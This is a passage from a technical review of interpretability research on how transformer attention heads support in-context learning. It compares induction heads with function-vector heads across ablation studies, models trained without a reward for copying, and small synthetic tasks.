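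In step 2, the heads attended to the colon just as strongly when the researchers swapped in a wrong label, but the copied information was weaker. A classifier trained to read a text's class from the colons did better than usual when the label was correct and worse when it was wrong. According to the paper, the label's own meaning and the copied text overlap within the vector, so they reinforce each other when they agree and interfere when they don't.

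If this is right, a demonstration's score depends on its label as well as its input, which the formula rules out. If a wrong label lowers the score inside the softmax by 1, then of two equally similar demonstrations, the correctly labelled one gets a weight of 0.73 and the wrongly labelled one gets 0.27. An averaging head could therefore give some wrong labels less weight without a separate mechanism for detecting them.

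The researchers then cut connections in every layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. This model was right 68.6% of the time with four demonstrations and 50.7% with none.

| Connection cut | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Change after cutting as many random connections |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration's text to its colon | −30.6 | −1.6 |
| Test text to its colon | −28.4 | −0.6 |
| Demonstration's colon to its label | −3.4 | −0.2 |
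| Labels to the final colon | −10.2 | −0.1 |

Demonstrations add 17.9 points here, and disconnecting the final colon from the labels removes 10.2 of them. The remaining 7.7 points must come from routes that the formula doesn't include.

Removing the copy from colon to label lowers accuracy by only 3.4 points, although the induction head should then have little to distinguish one demonstration from another. Information from the text may reach the labels directly instead of through the colon. Or the labels may help mainly by showing which words count as answers, which requires no matching.

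Gathering the text matters most. Cutting it in the demonstrations lowers accuracy to 38%, well below the model's accuracy with no demonstrations, possibly because the labels of unreadable demonstrations still bias the answer towards the most common label. Gathering also continues into higher layers than a strict sequence of steps would suggest. Cutting it in the bottom quarter of the layers lowers accuracy by 5.0 points, and the loss keeps growing as the cuts extend upwards.

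The paper describes several bypass routes. Copies of the circuit can run in parallel in different layers. Information about the test input can also go straight to the output without any retrieval, which amounts to in-weights learning. The final colon can also attend to earlier colons instead of labels. The model processes each earlier colon as if it ended a shorter prompt, so that position already holds a prediction of the next label. A head that attends there copies this prediction instead of the actual label. Blocking this route lowered performance by between 0.8 and 1.6 points.

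At layer 34 of the 70-billion-parameter model, a simple classifier that used the gathered information to choose the label with the nearest average vector was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 66.2% for the full model's own answers. The comparison favors the classifier, which had 256 labelled examples to learn from, while the prompts had only a few. Still, the result suggests that the later layers, where most of the retrieval happens, contribute little to recognizing what a text is.

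### Several heads at once

The formula describes one head, while a language model adds up the outputs of many. In the same experiments, more than half of the heads that attended strongly to labels did not favour the correct labels. The heads that did varied from task to task, with partial overlap. That may be why the single best head for all tasks in GPT-J reproduced the model's answers less well than a head chosen for each task.

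If every head copies labels with a positive strength $c_h$, their sum is still an average of the labels. The weight on demonstration $i$ is

$$\bar{w}_i = \frac{\sum_h c_h\, w_{hi}}{\sum_h c_h}$$

where $w_{hi}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives it. No single sharpness need produce these combined weights, though, and unselective heads can change the answer. Suppose one of four demonstrations is positive, the test review is positive, and one good head gives the positive demonstration a weight of 0.8. If a second head with equal strength spreads its attention evenly, the positive label's share falls to 0.53. With two such heads it falls to 0.43, and the answer becomes "negative". A model with many unselective heads will therefore lean towards the most frequent label in the prompt, a known bias of language models that the paper attributes to these heads.

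### Heads that follow the context

In ordinary text, the same token may have been followed by different tokens in different places. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, built sequences with this difficulty by putting a few random tokens into several fixed orders, or chunks, such as a b c, b c a and c b a, and repeating the chunks in shuffled order. The token c is followed by a in the chunk b c a, but by b in the chunk c b a, so an induction head that attends equally to everything that has followed c can't predict which comes next. A harder version also arranged the chunks into larger repeating groups.

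Saanum and colleagues tested three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and all three learned to predict the sequences from the prompt alone. Some induction heads in later layers, which they call adaptive, came to attend to successors from earlier copies of the same chunk. Induction heads in earlier layers were static and never learned to tell the chunks apart. When the researchers removed all the induction heads, the two smaller models fell to chance and the largest did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

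To find out what guides the adaptive heads, Saanum and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each head's output to detect whether the current chunk was the same as the previous one. The classifier was more than 90% accurate for several heads. One of these, in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, was a previous-token head. When they removed it, an induction head in the next layer still attended mainly to tokens that had followed the current token earlier in the context, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose those from the right chunk.

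In the textbook circuit, removing the previous-token head would stop the matching altogether. Here, other heads presumably still supplied the immediately preceding token, while the removed head passed on information from further back. Chains of previous-token heads can carry such information, as in the eight-layer transformer of Akyürek and colleagues.

"Adaptive" describes how the attention changes over the prompt, but the matching rule may stay fixed. A head that always compares the last few tokens would also improve as the chunks repeat, because there would be more long matches to find. The partial matching that D'Angelo and colleagues analysed would behave this way. The formula may therefore still hold on these sequences if each "input" is a stretch of several tokens rather than only the latest one.

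The result of a test in plain English is harder to explain by longer matches. One prompt mentions San Antonio with its Alamo and San Francisco with its bridge, and ends with the writer recalling the Alamo and how much they liked "San". An adaptive head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while a static head attended to both about equally. Few of the words just before the final "San" match those before the first one. The word "Alamo" also comes after "Antonio" in the prompt, so the vector at "Antonio" cannot contain information from that mention. The model either formed the link at the later mention of the Alamo or learned it in training. Similar results on 32 prompts suggest that a model's knowledge can affect the similarity itself, not only add to the answer afterwards.

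### The layers between the heads

The predictor has no MLP layers, although these hold a large share of a transformer's weights. One way to estimate what this omission costs is to remove an MLP and see whether copying suffers. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, did this in eight small models using a synthetic copying task, which ought to suit induction heads well. One ablation removed the strongest induction head and another removed the whole MLP in the same layer. Positive numbers mean worse copying:

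| Model | Removing the head | Removing the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| distilgpt2 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| gpt2 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| gpt2-medium | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| opt-125m | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| opt-350m | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| pythia-70m | 1.41 | 2.16 |
| pythia-160m | 1.65 | 0.65 |
| pythia-410m | 0.09 | −0.27 |

The MLP mattered more in five models and less in three. In pythia-410m, removing it slightly improved copying. The contrast in pythia-70m (2.16 against 1.41) is weaker than it looks, because the damage from removing the head was within the spread of 24 random head removals. The head's effect fell outside the spread for random removals only in opt-125m, pythia-160m and pythia-410m.

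These changes are small relative to the scores, which have magnitudes between 11 and 18, so most of the copying survived in every case. A model with several induction heads can lose one without much harm, as Singh and colleagues found in their small networks. An MLP is also a much larger component than a head. The results show that copying often depends on MLPs, but they don't show what the MLPs contribute. The MLPs might help prepare the vectors that the head compares, process the head's output, or do something unrelated that the rest of the network needs.

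### Removing induction heads from language models

The differences so far concern how induction heads work and leave open how much few-shot learning depends on them. Olsson and colleagues ablated heads only in small models and measured the fall in loss. Crosbie and Shutova (2024) later removed the highest-scoring induction heads from language models and measured performance on tasks. Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) summarize the result in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* as a significant drop in performance on both ordinary language tasks and abstract pattern recognition.

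Pouw and colleagues report an even stronger effect in SpiritLM, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that handles speech as well as text. Each demonstration pairs a sentence with a recording of it, and the model then has to speak a new sentence. Removing the top induction heads eliminated its ability to learn this from demonstrations. The right recording never appears in the prompt, so the model can't do the task by copying labels as the formula does. The heads might instead track the model's place in the written sentence as it speaks, much as Olsson and colleagues' translation head found the next word in another language.

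Yin and Steinhardt asked whether such results really come from induction. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. To find the latter, they first recorded each head's average output $\bar{a}$ over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the labels in a prompt, which hides the task, and replaced the head's output with that average. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

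$$S_{\text{FV}} = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ a := \bar{a}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

A head that works like the weighted-average predictor should score low. Its output is useful because it differs between test inputs such as "cherry" and "carrot", and averaging over prompts removes that difference, leaving only a mixture of the task's labels. A high score means that the head's output encodes which task to perform, and the rest of the network applies that task to the test input. Inserting the sum of the average outputs of the top 2% of heads into shuffled prompts restored most of the lost accuracy in most models.

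Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families. They removed 1% to 20% of the heads by replacing each head's output with its average over all the tasks, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations per prompt. Most of these tasks were not used to choose the function-vector heads.

At first their results agreed with those of Crosbie and Shutova. Removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads lowered it even more, especially in larger models, but the two effects converged as the researchers removed more heads.

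### Why the two kinds of head are easy to confuse

The strongest induction heads and the strongest function-vector heads overlap little. Seven of the 12 models have no head in the top 2% on both measures, and the other five have an overlap of 5% to 15%. But function-vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Pythia 6.9B has 1,024 heads, so its top 2% is about 20 heads, and a function-vector head at the 92nd percentile for induction would rank about 82nd. Removing the top 20 induction heads would leave that head in place, but removing the top 10%, or 102 heads, would remove it too. An experimenter who looked only at induction scores would then attribute the damage to the loss of induction.

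To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations but left the top 2% of function-vector heads in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. In the reverse experiment, which spared the top induction heads, removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The two kinds of head had similar effects only in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters.

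The ranking reversed when the measure was falling loss. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads hurt performance on this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as the models got larger. Olsson and colleagues could therefore be right about the quantity they measured even if induction heads contribute little to learning tasks.

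The way Yin and Steinhardt chose the heads favours function-vector heads in the comparison. They chose these for their effect on answers in few-shot tasks, but chose induction heads for where they attend in random text, so it would be surprising if function-vector heads mattered less on similar tasks. This doesn't explain the more striking result, that removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random heads.

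Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same overall pattern in newer models with 3 billion parameters, but how much induction heads mattered depended on how the model was built. One model started with four layers and grew to 36 during training by duplicating layers from the middle. Another applied the same block of layers twice in each pass. Removing many induction heads, while again sparing the top function-vector heads, hurt few-shot performance more in these two models than in a conventional one, though function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads in all three.

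Of the 12 strongest induction heads in the grown model, ten descended from just two heads in the original four-layer network. The share of in-context learning that depends on induction evidently varies among transformers, even those trained on the same text.

### Does one kind of head develop from the other?

Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers never saw the opposite change. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when the induction heads appeared, but kept improving long after their induction scores levelled off.

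One possible explanation is that induction is a stepping stone, a simple mechanism that some heads later replace with a better one. This doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Alternatively, the heads that seem to change may do both induction and function-vector work, with lower induction scores because their attention is divided. If so, removing function-vector heads with little induction behaviour should do less harm, but it still did considerable harm.

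Neither observation shows whether induction has to come first. A head could pass through an induction phase simply because copying is easy to learn and reduces the loss early in training. Testing this requires training a model in a setting where copying does little to reduce the loss.

### Training without a reward for copying

Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained such a model, HAPAX, with 1 billion parameters and the same design as Pythia. During training, they ignored the loss on any token that an induction head could have predicted from an earlier repetition in the same context. If "the old dog" appears twice, the second "the" still counts toward the loss, but the second "old" and "dog" do not. The model still reads these words but is not trained to predict them. This removed 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss. They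 compared HAPAX with an ordinary model trained on the same text.

Copying suffered badly in HAPAX, which was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model on random sequences that repeat. On tasks that require picking the answer out of the prompt, HAPAX also did worse in nearly all cases where the two models clearly differed. Only one of its heads scored above 80% on prefix matching, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model. Even the heads that still attended to the right token often failed to copy it. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six made the correct token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model.

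Sahin and colleagues then tested 34 tasks that call for a new answer, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word. HAPAX learned these at about the same point in training as the ordinary model. The two models differed significantly on 22 of the tasks, and HAPAX did better on 13 of those. In some tasks, the right answer can appear as another demonstration's label, so they also built prompts that excluded it. With these prompts, HAPAX did better on 26 of 28 tasks. Excluding the answer changed the ordinary model's accuracy by an average of 4.7 percentage points and HAPAX's by only 0.8, so the ordinary model had gained a few points by copying labels on tasks that weren't supposed to involve copying.

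Function-vector heads still formed in HAPAX, and ablating them still harmed these tasks. This counts against the idea that strong induction heads must form first, though not decisively, because some weaker prefix matching remained. Training for a stricter version of the model also ignored tokens that closely resemble a repeated one, such as "National" with and without a preceding space. This version copied even less, with an 89% drop on random repetition, but did better than the ordinary model on only seven of 24 tasks. When the answer was not in the prompt, it did better on 16 of 26. Some of the lost accuracy may come from having less to learn from, since training ignored more than half of the tokens.

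HAPAX also separates the two measures of in-context learning, because its score for falling loss got worse over training while its few-shot skills developed normally. Sahin and colleagues recalculated the score using only positions where copying could not have given the right token. The ordinary model and HAPAX improved gradually and to a similar extent at these positions, without the sudden jump that Olsson and colleagues had associated with in-context learning. The jump therefore seems to mark the arrival of copying in particular.

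### Answers that are not in the prompt

*Beyond Induction Heads* modifies Reddy's task to look more closely, in a small network, at how a model can learn from demonstrations without copying a label. Each of three tasks assigns a label to each of 64 classes. A prompt shows four demonstrations from one task, then an item from a class that isn't among them. To answer, a two-layer network has to work out which task the demonstrations come from and recall from its weights the label that task assigns to the item's class.

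The network learned this in three phases. It first ignored the demonstrations and predicted from the test item alone, with an accuracy of 30% to 40%. It then began to attend to the labels in the prompt but not to their items, and accuracy rose to about 75%. Finally, the first layer joined each item to its label, the second layer attended to these pairs, and accuracy reached 100%.

The middle phase uses labels in a way that the weighted-average predictor cannot. The paper analyses a simpler version with two tasks and $K$ classes, in which every class has its own label and the two tasks never agree. The network knows from its weights that the answer is one of two labels, A or B. If B already appears in the prompt, it belongs to another class, so the answer must be A. With four demonstrations, the wrong candidate appears with probability $4/(K-1)$. Guessing in the remaining cases gives an accuracy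 of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{K-1}$$

or 63% with 16 classes. The trained networks came close to the predicted accuracies. A label's presence in the prompt counts against it here, whereas in an average it can only count in its favour.

The first layer of the final circuit still copies each item to its label, as a previous-token head does in an induction circuit. But the context contains no matching item, so the second layer uses the pairs to infer the task, and the answer comes from what the network has memorized. This resembles how function-vector heads work, though a network with two attention layers and three tasks can't show that language models develop such heads in the same way. With several heads per layer, accuracy rose more smoothly, but the attention patterns of individual heads still changed abruptly. Similar changes could therefore occur in a language model even if its learning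 curve is smooth.

### Matching on meaning

Defenders of induction heads can reply that these experiments define induction too narrowly. Yin and Steinhardt select induction heads by their behavior on repeated random tokens, where only literal matches exist. HAPAX removes the reward for literal repetition, and its stricter version extends this only to tokens with very similar vectors. Both experiments could miss a head that matches "March" with "July" because both are months. Olsson and colleagues proposed this looser matching from the start, but supported it with anecdotes.

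There is now better evidence for abstract matching. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* describes heads that compare the meanings gathered at the colons, so the test sentence and the demonstrations needn't share any words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht and colleagues, 2025) describes separate heads for concepts. According to Sahin and colleagues, these concept heads matter more than literal induction heads in tasks such as translation, where a model has to express the same meaning in different words. Concept heads also developed in HAPAX, so that model's success is not evidence against abstract matching. Saanum and colleagues list further varieties that other researchers have called semantic and symbolic induction heads.

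Matching on meaning lets more inputs count as similar, which the formula already allows through its kernel. It can't by itself produce an answer that is missing from the prompt. To do that, the head would have to copy something other than the label.

A small change to the circuit would be enough in principle. The previous-token head leaves both the label $y_i$ and the input $u_i$ at each label's position, so the value matrix could pass on the difference between them. If the network then adds the average difference to the test input, the result is

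$$\hat{y} = u_* + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, (y_i - u_i)$$

Suppose the vectors for Japan and Kenya are (1, 0) and (2, 0), and those for Tokyo and Nairobi are (1, 1) and (2, 1). Each capital differs from its country by (0, 1). If France is (4, 0), the formula gives (4, 1), which would be the vector for Paris, even though Paris isn't in the prompt. Averaging the labels with equal weights gives (1.5, 1), halfway between Tokyo and Nairobi.

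In this example, the attention weights make no difference because every demonstration supplies the same vector, (0, 1), though real vectors for countries and capitals are unlikely to be so tidy. The head's output would be the same for any test country, so averaging over prompts would preserve it, and it could restore the right answer when the labels are shuffled. By Yin and Steinhardt's test, the head would count as a function-vector head, even though it still computes a similarity-weighted average.
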